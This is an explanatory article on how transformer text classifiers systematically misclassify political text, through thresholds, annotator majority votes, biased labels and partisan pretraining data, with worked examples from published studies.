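# Political Bias and Systematic Misclassification in Transformer Text Classifiers

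## How transformer classifiers label political text, and what makes an error biased

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a fixed set of classes, such as toxic or acceptable, true or false, or for or against a candidate. Most current classifiers use the transformer, a neural network design that represents each word using the words around it. Developers pretrain a transformer on large amounts of ordinary text, then turn it into a classifier in one of two ways. A fine-tuned classifier is trained further on labelled examples of a single task. A prompted classifier is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, given written instructions that list the labels to choose from. Platforms use classifiers to find posts that may break their rules, and social scientists use them to measure hostility and opinion in collections of text too large for anyone to read.

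Every classifier makes mistakes, but political bias here means systematic misclassification, or error whose rate or direction depends on a text's viewpoint, speaker, target or source. This differs from the political slant that researchers measure by giving chatbots opinion surveys, although that slant may contribute to it.

### From comment to label

A reader posted the comment "Let thouse [sic] who curse our flag repent or be cursed" on a news site. It is included in Civil Comments, a public archive of about 1.8 million such comments with toxicity ratings from crowd workers. *The Silent Vote* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language model scores, reports that 47.8% of the comment's raters called it toxic.

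The standard fine-tuned design comes from *BERT*, in which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) described the model of that name. The model first splits the comment into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. "Flag" is probably one token, and "thouse" is probably several. A special token is added at the front to represent the whole text. In the smaller version of BERT, each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers revise these vectors in turn. At each layer, every token's vector takes in information from all the others, to its left and right, so the vector for "cursed" differs here from what it would be in a fairy tale. BERT learned to do this in pretraining, by predicting hidden tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

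A classifier needs one verdict per comment, so the last step uses only the final vector of the token in front. Call it $c$. Fine-tuning adds a row of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot c}}$$

Training adjusts the new weights and the 110 million older ones together to raise the probability of each comment's gold label, the label that counts as correct. The weights can encode any regularity that helps, including the mere presence of a word like "cursed". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that reducing a text to a single vector also discards context that the other tokens' vectors still hold.

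A prompted classifier receives the comment as part of a longer text. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, built their prompts from a role for the model, a task description, a definition or set of rules, the text itself and the permitted form of answer. A simpler prompt in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) instructs the model to output 1 if a text is hate speech and 0 if it is not. The model still turns the whole input into tokens and contextual vectors, though usually with context from the left only, and it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Prompting adds no classification layer and changes no weights. The prompt specifies the task, as labelled examples do in fine-tuning, and its wording affects the results. When Maggini and colleagues replaced a general prompt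 with one containing an expert's definition of fake news, one model's score on a Spanish dataset fell by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave models political personas and found that the personas changed the models' tendency to call content harmful but hardly changed their overall accuracy.

Some researchers take the word that the model produces as the label and stop there. Others compute a score from the raw values $z_+$ and $z_-$ that the model gives to the two permitted answers, "toxic" and "not toxic":

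$$s = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

Even the choice of answer letter can change this score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) had models choose between A and B, and swapping which letter stood for "true" shifted the probabilities so much that the researchers assigned the letters at random throughout. A language model gave the flag comment a toxicity score of 0.766 when the calculation included only the permitted labels. The score dropped to 0.599 when *The Silent Vote* also counted the probability on words close in meaning to those labels.

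The remaining choice is the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text as toxic. Both scores put the comment above the customary threshold of 0.5, so it is flagged. If the gold label follows the majority of raters, it is "not toxic" and the flag is an error. With a threshold of 0.8, the same comment would not be flagged and there would be no error. If the threshold stayed at 0.5 but 40% of raters were enough for a toxic gold label, the same comment would be correctly flagged.

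The choice of threshold has large effects when a model labels many posts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran language models over 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Crowd annotators called 7.6% of the posts toxic, but one open model, Qwen2.5, flagged 57% at a threshold of 0.5. Scores from prompted models can also be badly overconfident. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), the model reported a toxicity score of 0.97 where the human average was 0.49. Developers of a fine-tuned classifier can tune the threshold on held-out labelled examples. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), for instance, searched for the threshold that caught the most positives while keeping at least 40% of the flags correct. Developers can't do this with a prompted model that returns only a word, because there is no score to apply a threshold to.

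### What a wrong label costs, and how to count it

Most of the evidence on political text comes from four tasks, including hate speech, toxicity and misinformation detection. Hate speech classifiers look for attacks on people over attributes such as race, religion or sex, and toxicity classifiers look for rude or abusive language more broadly. In both tasks, a wrong flag can get a post removed or reduce its audience, and a missed one leaves the people under attack exposed to the abuse. In misinformation detection, a wrong flag labels a true or arguable claim as false.

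Stance detection classifies a text as for or against a stated target, such as a politician or a law, so a mistake can count an opponent as a supporter. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* that such labels can be used to infer a user's political orientation. An error may therefore misclassify the person as well as the post. Sentiment analysis labels only the tone of a text, as positive or negative, and treating tone as position can cause errors. For example, "It is a disgrace that they voted this law down" is negative in tone but favours the law.

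Every text in a test set is a true positive (TP, harmful and flagged), a false positive (FP, harmless and flagged), a true negative (TN, harmless and left alone) or a false negative (FN, harmful and missed). The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

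Stance and sentiment have no harmful class, but the same formulas work if one label, "against" for instance, plays that part.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports counts for a toxicity classifier tested on 4,000 Civil Comments posts: 196 true positives, 118 false positives, 3,566 true negatives and 120 false negatives. The false positive rate is therefore 3.2%, the false negative rate 38%, precision 62% and balanced accuracy 79%. Plain accuracy is 94%, but only 316 of the comments were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would reach 92%, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. The paper infers from the near-equal counts of 118 and 120 that the model doesn't lean toward over-flagging or under-detection. The rates hardly support that, since the classifier missed more than a third of the toxic comments and flagged about one in 31 of the harmless ones. The totals also don't show whose comments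 were wrongly flagged. On inspection, the researchers found that the false positives were politically affiliated or emotional comments without harassment.

### Random and systematic error

Error is random, for present purposes, if texts with the same gold label run the same risk of a mistake whatever their viewpoint, speaker, target or source. Suppose that a share $\pi_A$ of one camp's posts and a share $\pi_B$ of another's are toxic by the gold labels, and that the classifier has the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) on both. The gap between the shares it flags is then, on average,

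$$f_A - f_B = (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

A real gap shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the classifier does better than chance. If there is no real gap, the classifier does not create one.

Systematic error has no such limit. Yue and Vance, who prove a more general version of this result, give an example from online conversations in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of reply. A classifier finds 80% of the toxic comments at every depth. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of a thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. The measured toxicity rate therefore rises by 0.9 points per level. If the top level and the sixth reply level were instead two political camps, the classifier would flag 12.5% of one camp's posts and 17.9% of the other's, though both are equally toxic.

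They measured an error of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. This error would become political bias if one side of a dispute addressed its opponents directly more often than the other.

A highly accurate classifier can still make biased errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared human labels on 448,000 comments with those from Perspective, a widely used Google toxicity scorer that closes at the end of 2026. Perspective was 92% accurate but over-flagged comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The correlation between its errors and these disclosures was only 0.121, but using its labels in a regression produced a negative effect of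 likes on toxicity that did not appear with the human labels.

Applying the same classifier to everyone does not eliminate bias either. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), a comparison of conservative posts on Truth Social and Reddit, defends its use of Perspective by arguing that any systematic bias is shared across the platforms. That holds only if the classifier's error rates are the same on both, which would need to be checked.

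### Four comparisons

To find systematic misclassification, researchers split texts by speaker, source, viewpoint expressed or the group targeted, and compare the errors in each set.

Datasets seldom record who wrote a text, so comparisons by speaker often rely on proxies such as dialect. Dubreuil and colleagues used software to sort tweets about American politicians into African American and Standard American English, and compared how often language models recognised support or opposition in each. The differences between dialects were small. Separate tests comparing simple and complex prose found larger differences. They caution that not all African Americans use African American English and that not everyone who uses it is African American.

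Comparing by viewpoint means measuring a classifier's errors separately for texts that express different political positions. In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, Grimminger and Klinger (2021) fine-tuned BERT on tweets from the 2020 US election. It missed 38% of the tweets against Joe Biden but 19% of those against Donald Trump, and the corpus had about half as many tweets against Biden as against Trump. The classifier in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) recognised right-leaning documents more reliably than left-leaning ones.

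Studies of targets test whether errors depend on the group that a text mentions or attacks. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) drew on tweets by members of the US House of Representatives, from a dataset that recorded each member's party. Its bias test, however, used about 2,000 tweets that mentioned identities, so it tested for bias related to words for groups, regardless of the tweeter's party.

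Comparisons by source examine how models treat different news outlets. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which language models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones, and *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites a similar result for Bangladesh. These outlet ratings don't establish that a model misclassified any particular article.

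A result on one of these comparisons does not carry over to another, because each can group the same text differently. The flag comment expresses a patriotic view, targets people who curse the flag, and comes from a news site's comment section, while its anonymous author could belong to any party or race. A classifier that over-flags any post mentioning Muslims may over-flag their defenders as much as their critics, which produces a gap by target but none by viewpoint. A dialect gap produces a viewpoint gap only to the extent that people who write in that dialect differ in their opinions from other writers.

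*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes had the strongest association with language models' false toxicity flags. Such errors could affect everyone who discusses politics, whatever their views. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites evidence that posts by conservatives, transgender users and Black users are prone to removal, but without gold labels, removal counts can't show how many of those removals were mistakes.

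None of the four compares dissenters with everybody else. Dissenting text opposes an authority or expresses a view held by a minority of the relevant public, so whether a text qualifies depends on when and where someone wrote it. A tweet against Trump opposed the sitting president in October 2020 but not four months later, when Biden held the office. In most American settings, the flag comment is a rebuke to dissenters. To mark dissent, a dataset would need to record the date, the country, the authority and the state of public opinion.

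Researchers usually have cruder data. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) assembled twelve datasets labeled for political leaning, but left and right labels do not show who holds power. Annotators also often lack context. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers on abuse datasets and found that only 15 gave annotators any context and only 14 asked them to identify the target. Few datasets have the labels needed to test the mathematical model in *Spiral of Silence* (2025), which predicts that moderation relying on users' flags can suppress posts for being unpopular with the dominant group, and that even moderation aimed only at toxicity can leave ideological minorities worse off.

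### Error against which standard?

The gold label for a political text may be in dispute, so an "error" is always a disagreement with some standard. Grimminger and Klinger had two students label the same 100 tweets and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first round, the students scored above 0.8 on stance toward Trump and Biden but −0.02 on hatefulness. Their agreement on hatefulness reached 0.73 in the third round, after two revisions of the guidelines. The revised guidelines counted name-calling as hateful, including "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon", which was a political choice. One annotator then labelled the whole corpus. A classifier that had done almost perfectly on an older hate speech corpus flagged 93% of the tweets she had labelled as not hateful.

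Labels also depend on what annotators see. Yue and Vance report that raters who saw a set of replies alone called 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who also saw the comment being answered called 1.2% toxic. Misinformation research often uses a fact-checking organisation's labels as the standard. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used labels from PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, to set its cut-off for misleading posts, so an error there is a disagreement with PolitiFact.

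Even when the labeling standard is disputed, a finding of bias deserves more trust if it holds across several cut-offs than if it depends on one. Yue and Vance varied the share of raters who had to call a comment toxic for its gold label to be toxic, from 30% to 80%, and at every setting the two Claude models overstated how much toxicity changes with reply depth. Bias is harder to detect when the gold labels themselves are biased against a viewpoint. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would have an error rate of zero for every group, so none of the measures above would detect the bias.

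## How annotators' politics enter the training labels

A gold label usually starts as several annotators' separate judgments of one text. Training requires a single label, so dataset builders combine the judgments, most often by majority vote.

### From five votes to one label

In a hypothetical example, five annotators label the post "The governor lied about our schools and should be ashamed." The three who support the governor call it toxic, while the two who oppose the governor consider it ordinary criticism. The dataset records only the majority label, toxic. A post that all five called toxic would get the same entry, so the training data doesn't show that two annotators disagreed.

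During training, the model outputs a probability $p$ that the post is toxic, and a penalty grows as $p$ moves away from the label. Suppose there are many posts like this one, which the model can't tell apart, and a share $m$ of them carry the label toxic. The average penalty is

$$L(p) = -m\log p - (1-m)\log(1-p)$$

and it is lowest at $p = m$. Now suppose that 60% of the annotator pool supports the governor, that supporters always call such posts toxic and opponents never do, and that each post goes to five people drawn at random. Supporters win the vote on a share

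$$m = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

of the posts. Nothing in a post reveals which five people labelled it, so the model's best answer is 0.68 every time, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flags all of them. Supporters make up 60% of the pool, win 68% of the labels and get their way on 100% of the flags. If they made up 40% of the pool instead, $m$ would be 0.32 and the classifier would flag none.

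Majority voting is meant to correct annotators' occasional mistakes. If each of five annotators independently mislabels a post one time in ten, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. That figure holds only if the mistakes are independent. When annotators who share a political view also judge a post the same way, the majority label depends on which political group has more annotators.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the labels that majority voting discards in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels was right on 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed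 ones. When it got a hateful-or-offensive case wrong, its average confidence was 0.71. Across disputed posts generally, about 70% of its predictions matched the majority label and about 30% matched the label of any annotator in the minority.

Part of the accuracy gap comes from the scoring, which counted a prediction as an error if it agreed with the outvoted annotator. The high confidence is harder to explain this way, and it fits the arithmetic above. Training on the vote shares instead of the winning label lowered that confidence to 0.65 but did not improve accuracy, and a model with a separate output for each annotator did worse on disputed posts. These results show that voting discards the minority's labels, but HateXplain does not record its annotators' politics, so we cannot tell which political views the outvoted annotators held.

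### How far apart the parties are

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) recorded their annotators' politics. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In a pilot, 66% of the 117 annotators were Democrats, 23% were Republicans and 11% were independents. If panels of five were drawn at random from such a pool, about 78% would have a Democratic majority and about 8% a Republican one. The researchers therefore set quotas for the main study. Twenty people, including at least six from each political group, rated each of 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos.

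The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the groups' majority verdicts. On general political comments, kappa was 0.43 between Democrats and independents, 0.39 between independents and Republicans, and 0.34 between Democrats and Republicans. On comments containing the word "abortion", it was still 0.36 between independents and Republicans, but Democrats agreed with neither group much beyond chance (0.03 and 0.05). On comments containing "gun", no two groups agreed beyond chance.

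Some of the disagreements were about dissent. One comment challenged public health messaging by dismissing COVID-19 coverage as fear-mongering, and it contained no profanity. Democrats as a group marked it offensive and Republicans did not, so its gold label would depend on who was on the panel. Republicans were somewhat stricter about swearing, marking 94% of the general comments containing "fuck" as offensive, against 88% for Democrats. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the general comments they found offensive, and independents 17%.

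An unbalanced pool of annotators would matter less if they could judge on behalf of people with other politics. The study tested this by asking each annotator which comments the other two groups would find offensive, a judgement the researchers call vicarious offence. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions on general comments with the accuracy of using the predicting group's own opinions instead.

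| Whose offence | Predicted by | Agreement of prediction (kappa) | Agreement of predictors' own opinion (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Predicting the other side's answers improved annotators' agreement with that side by at most 0.04 over answering for themselves. Independents' own answers matched Republicans' answers better than their predictions of those answers did. Predictors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched the Democrats' actual answers no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A dataset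 builder who saw only the agreement between predictors would think the labels reliable.

Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to play a member of one party and predict what would offend a member of another. Its answers agreed more with a majority vote of existing classifiers than with the human raters.

The study's other half was a noise audit of those classifiers. A noise audit measures how much competent judges disagree on the same cases, and it needs no gold labels. The researchers ran nine offensive-speech classifiers on three million comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Eight were the same BERT model fine-tuned on eight different public datasets, and the ninth was a published RoBERTa model. Agreement across all nine, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.22 and 0.27 depending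 on the channel. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine. Exactly one classifier flagged 17.5% of the comments, so whether a platform flagged those would depend on its choice of training data. But the datasets differ in platform, topic and definition as well as in annotators, and the audit can't separate these causes.

Category definitions can introduce political bias before annotators label anything. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gathered nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election and gave human annotators and six language models the same category descriptions. The description of "conspiracy" includes a post that "rejects mainstream information" or frames events as elite deception. Read literally, it covers a good deal of dissenting text that doesn't allege a plot. The researchers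 report that annotators' ideology and party affiliation also shaped their labels, but they had only 34 annotators, so each political group is small. They based the released labels on a majority vote of the three best-performing language models, so the labels reflect the models' judgement rather than the annotators'.

### Mistake or perspective

The usual reply to all this is that some disagreement is plain error.

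*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a paper on labelling TikTok hate speech, describes the opposing view, increasingly common among researchers, that disagreement on subjective tasks is signal rather than noise. But annotators also disagree because they miss sarcasm, misunderstand instructions or click the wrong button, and keeping those votes as a minority viewpoint would keep the mistakes in the labels.

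Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether disagreement came from misreading by comparing the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. If it did, annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. But 58% of the pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive" shared more than half of their highlighted words, and their average overlap (0.59) was about the same as for pairs who agreed (0.57). This is evidence against misreading, but annotators may still have misunderstood the categories, since someone who confused "hateful" with "offensive" would highlight the same slur as everyone else. The researchers also concede that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could still be one person's error.

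Confusion about categories can explain much of the disagreement between annotators. Grimminger and Klinger's two students came to agree on hatefulness once the guidelines were clearer, presumably without any change in their politics. Expertise also affects labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had received training.

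Disagreement is stronger evidence of differing perspectives when it follows a known trait of the annotators. On the abortion comments, it split Republicans and independents from Democrats. The gun comments show no such pattern. Independents agreed with neither party, and careless or confused labelling would also produce the near-zero agreement found between all the groups. A useful check would be to split each party's annotators into two random halves and see whether the halves agree.

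Recent studies find patterns of this kind mainly for identity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the group that a text targeted gave higher toxicity ratings than annotators from within it to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asians. Neither result concerns political party, and the *ModelCitizens* ratings show that outsiders do not always under-react.

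### Building the slant in on purpose

None of this shows that a slant in the labels changes how a trained classifier behaves. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) tried to test that in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*. They began with 5,147 offensive and 10,420 harmless German tweets. They kept the offensive ones and replaced a third, two thirds or all of the harmless ones with tweets from a radical left-wing network, a radical right-wing network or a politically neutral stream, matched by topic. They counted all the new tweets as harmless without having anyone label them, reasoning that each network's members evidently tolerated them.

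With full replacement, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of offensive tweets caught, was 84.8% for the neutral data, 83.1% for the left-wing data and 78.7% for the right-wing data. The right-wing version scored lowest even when only a third of the tweets had been replaced. One offensive tweet mocked "Gutmenschen" (do-gooders), a favourite insult of the German right. The left-trained and neutral classifiers gave it probabilities of 0.54 and 0.53 of being offensive, but the right-trained one gave it 0.09, because the word appeared more often in the training tweets labelled harmless. The left-trained classifier gave a probability of 0.96 to a harmless tweet which argued that Angela Merkel, then chancellor, would have been history long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. The word for "chancellor" did not occur in that classifier's harmless training tweets.

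The two examples are more informative than the scores. The researchers tested each classifier on its own mixture of tweets, so the right-wing score may be lower only because right-wing tweets resembled the offensive ones more closely. Some may really have been offensive, in which case their labels were wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that right-wing hate speech may have been overrepresented among the offensive tweets. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads words in sequence. It had no pretraining, so it had to learn every association from these tweets, whereas a transformer classifier has already learned many during pretraining.

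### The Polish audit

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, looked for the same problem in a transformer that their own laboratory had built for research. The model is a fine-tuned Polish RoBERTa that scores a text's emotional tone from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive) rather than assigning it a class. Its training labels came from 20 psychology students, who rated 10,000 Polish political posts, with five students rating each post. The students were told to judge the emotion in the text, not their own reaction. The model did very well by the usual measure, as its scores correlated at 0.87 with the human ratings on held-out texts.

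The audit used the names of 24 well-known politicians from five party blocs. The researchers fed the model each name alone, then in neutral sentences (the politician takes the bus to work, or likes the colour blue) and in political ones (the politician opposes a tax reform). A name has no emotional tone, yet scores for names alone ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. The researchers then used a regression to predict these scores from party and gender, giving more weight to politicians who appeared more often in the training texts. This excluded two politicians who never appeared in them, leaving 22.

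To find the source, the researchers deleted the 459 training texts that named any of the politicians, less than 6% of the total, and trained a second model in the same way. The table shows each opposition bloc's lead, in points, over the right-wing coalition then in government, before and after the deletion.

| | Names: before | after | Neutral sentences: before | after | Political sentences: before | after |
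|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.83 | 1.55 | 3.71 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 0.75 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.73 | 3.70 | 9.09 | 5.93 | 2.72 | 0.77 |
| Confederation (far right) | 6.15 | 2.69 | 8.37 | 4.64 | 2.56 | 0.41 |
| New Left (left) | 3.03 | 0.76 | 5.46 | 3.38 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| Variance explained by party and gender | 66.5% | 42.1% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 66.2% | 10.4% |
| p-value | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.018 | 0.202 |

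The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if the scores were shuffled at random among the politicians. Before the deletion, all four opposition blocs led in all three settings. Afterwards, every lead shrank, but by very different amounts. On names alone, the Civic Coalition kept about a quarter of its lead and Third Way kept about two thirds. None of the remaining patterns was significant at the usual 0.05 level, but with so few politicians this is weak evidence that the bias was gone, and the researchers say some remained.

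Party and gender together explained 66.5% of the variance in the scores for bare names, while party alone explained 48.5%, with a p-value of 0.051. The sample contained only two women, Elżbieta Witek and Beata Szydło, both from the governing coalition, so the gender term accounts for two individuals' high scores. Adding it hardly changes the size of the party gaps but makes the overall fit look much stronger.

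Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that annotators' political views passed into the model. The deletion supports part of this, because removing a small set of labelled texts removed much of the gap. But it removed both the posts and the students' ratings of them, so it can't show which was responsible. The researchers argue against the posts as the cause because the average rating of the texts naming a politician did not explain that politician's score. However, those averages came from the same students, so they are not an independent measure of what the posts were like. A better test would keep the posts and change the ratings, for instance by having new annotators rate them with the names hidden. The mechanism has some outside support from a study the researchers cite, in which coders were more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration when they believed it came from a left-wing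 party.

There is little direct evidence of the students' politics. In the preprint, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) report that 15 of the 20 students answered an anonymous two-question survey sent five months after the labelling. Five agreed that the government should reduce income differences, five disagreed and five were neutral. All 15 agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. The survey did not ask which party they supported, and because it was anonymous, their answers could not be matched to their ratings. Names from the far-right Confederation scored higher than those from the New Left, the reverse of what might be expected from socially progressive annotators. The preprint suggests that the students may simply have disliked the government. The published version calls the survey tentative evidence and moves it to an appendix.

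If that reading is right, the bias ran against the party in power and in favour of its opponents, which is the opposite of penalising dissent. However, the audit tested names and did not compare texts by government supporters with texts by critics.

### Word lists as an alternative

The preprint recommended replacing such models with word lists, which it called an ideologically neutral alternative. People rate the emotion of each word on the list out of context, and a program averages the ratings of the words in a text. A politician's name has no rating, so it can't affect the score. In the published version, the researchers softened the claim, writing that word lists are less prone to bias and easier to inspect, but that nobody should assume they are free of it.

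A word list that gives negative emotional ratings to words like "protest", "strike" or "regime" would give a lower score to any text about opposition to a government, even if the text approves of the opposition. A researcher can at least look up a word's rating and change it, which is not possible with a weight inside a transformer.

Word lists are much less accurate than the transformer. In *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction*, a follow-up on the same Polish posts, Plisiecki (2026) found that word-list scores correlated at 0.57 with the human ratings of tone, against 0.88 for the transformer. Squaring these correlations shows that word lists capture about a third of the variation in the ratings, and the transformer about three quarters. Some of the transformer's advantage could come from reproducing the students' politics, since their ratings were also the test standard,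 but too few texts named the politicians to account for much of it. A simple average of word ratings also ignores grammar, so "not happy" scores much like "happy". The word ratings in this comparison came from another transformer, trained to predict human ratings of single words.

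## How partisan pretraining text changes a classifier's errors

Some of the text used to pretrain transformer classifiers is partisan. Wich and colleagues' German experiment could not test whether such text affects a classifier's errors, because their network had no pretraining. In the Polish audit, the part of the gap that remained after the deletions may have come from pretraining.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this effect directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by further pretraining copies of one model on different political texts, then fine-tuning all of them on the same labels.

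### The design

Feng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They assembled six English text collections of roughly equal size: left, centre and right news, and left, centre and right Reddit posts. They sorted the news using ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning, and the Reddit posts using published lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums. They also ran a hate speech filter over the collections so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing rather than slurs.

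Each copy of RoBERTa then continued its pretraining on one collection, predicting hidden words as before. A copy trained on text where "border" often appears near "invasion" will end up with a different vector for "border" from one trained on text where it often appears near "families". Fine-tuning starts from these altered weights and can overwrite associations that the labelled examples contradict, but the examples provide no signal to correct the others.

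Every classifier started from the same RoBERTa model and used the same labelled examples and training settings, so only the extra pretraining text differed. Any annotator bias in the labels was therefore the same for all the classifiers and can't alone explain a difference between them.

The design isolates the effect of the pretraining text but can't separate the text's politics from its other features. Left and right Reddit forums also differ in topics, slang and post length (45 tokens on average against 50). Unmodified RoBERTa is an imperfect baseline too, because it had no extra pretraining. Classifiers built on the centre collections would have been a better baseline, but Feng and colleagues used those collections only to study the models' leanings. The cleanest comparison is therefore between classifiers pretrained on left and right text from the same medium.

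### Overall scores

The tests used two versions of a hate speech collection, with 159,872 and 276,872 texts, and a misinformation collection of 29,556 items with truth labels from PolitiFact. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. An asterisk marks a significant difference from unmodified RoBERTa at the 0.05 level.

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech, smaller set | Hate speech, larger set | Misinformation |
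|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84* |
| Right news | 88.45 | 89.30* | 86.51* |
| Right Reddit | 88.34* | 89.87 | 86.01* |

The best and worst classifiers differ by less than one point on hate speech but by up to 2.8 points on misinformation, where the two pretrained on right-leaning text did worst. Misinformation also had the fewest training examples (20,690, against 76,736 and 132,909 for hate speech). This may explain the larger effect, since fine-tuning had less data to override what the model learned in pretraining, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

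The significance tests covered only these overall scores. Across balanced accuracy and F1, 12 of the 24 comparisons with unmodified RoBERTa were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Eleven of the 12 were losses, and the exception was a gain of 0.6 points in F1 for the left Reddit model on the smaller hate speech set. Feng and colleagues did not test left against right directly, and they reported no tests for the breakdowns by target group and news source, which their main conclusions depend on.

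### Errors by target group

They conclude that left-leaning pretraining helps a classifier with hate speech against minorities, such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while right-leaning pretraining tends to help with hate speech against dominant groups, such as men and white people. They also published precision and recall for each group, which show the kind of error behind each gap. The table gives average percentages for the two classifiers pretrained on left-leaning text (L) and the two pretrained on right-leaning text (R). The "wrong flags" columns give the share of all flags that were wrong.

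| Target group | Accuracy, L | R | Hateful texts missed, L | R | Wrong flags, L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.4 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 18.4 | 22.2 |
| Muslims | 89.9 | 89.0 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.1 | 88.7 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Jews | 89.7 | 89.4 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 18.1 | 20.7 |
| Asians | 91.1 | 90.2 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Latinos | 91.2 | 89.6 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
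| Women | 87.1 | 86.2 | 23.5 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 88.6 | 25.9 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| Men | 85.9 | 85.3 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| White people | 85.7 | 86.6 | 25.9 | 27.2 | 21.8 | 18.5 |

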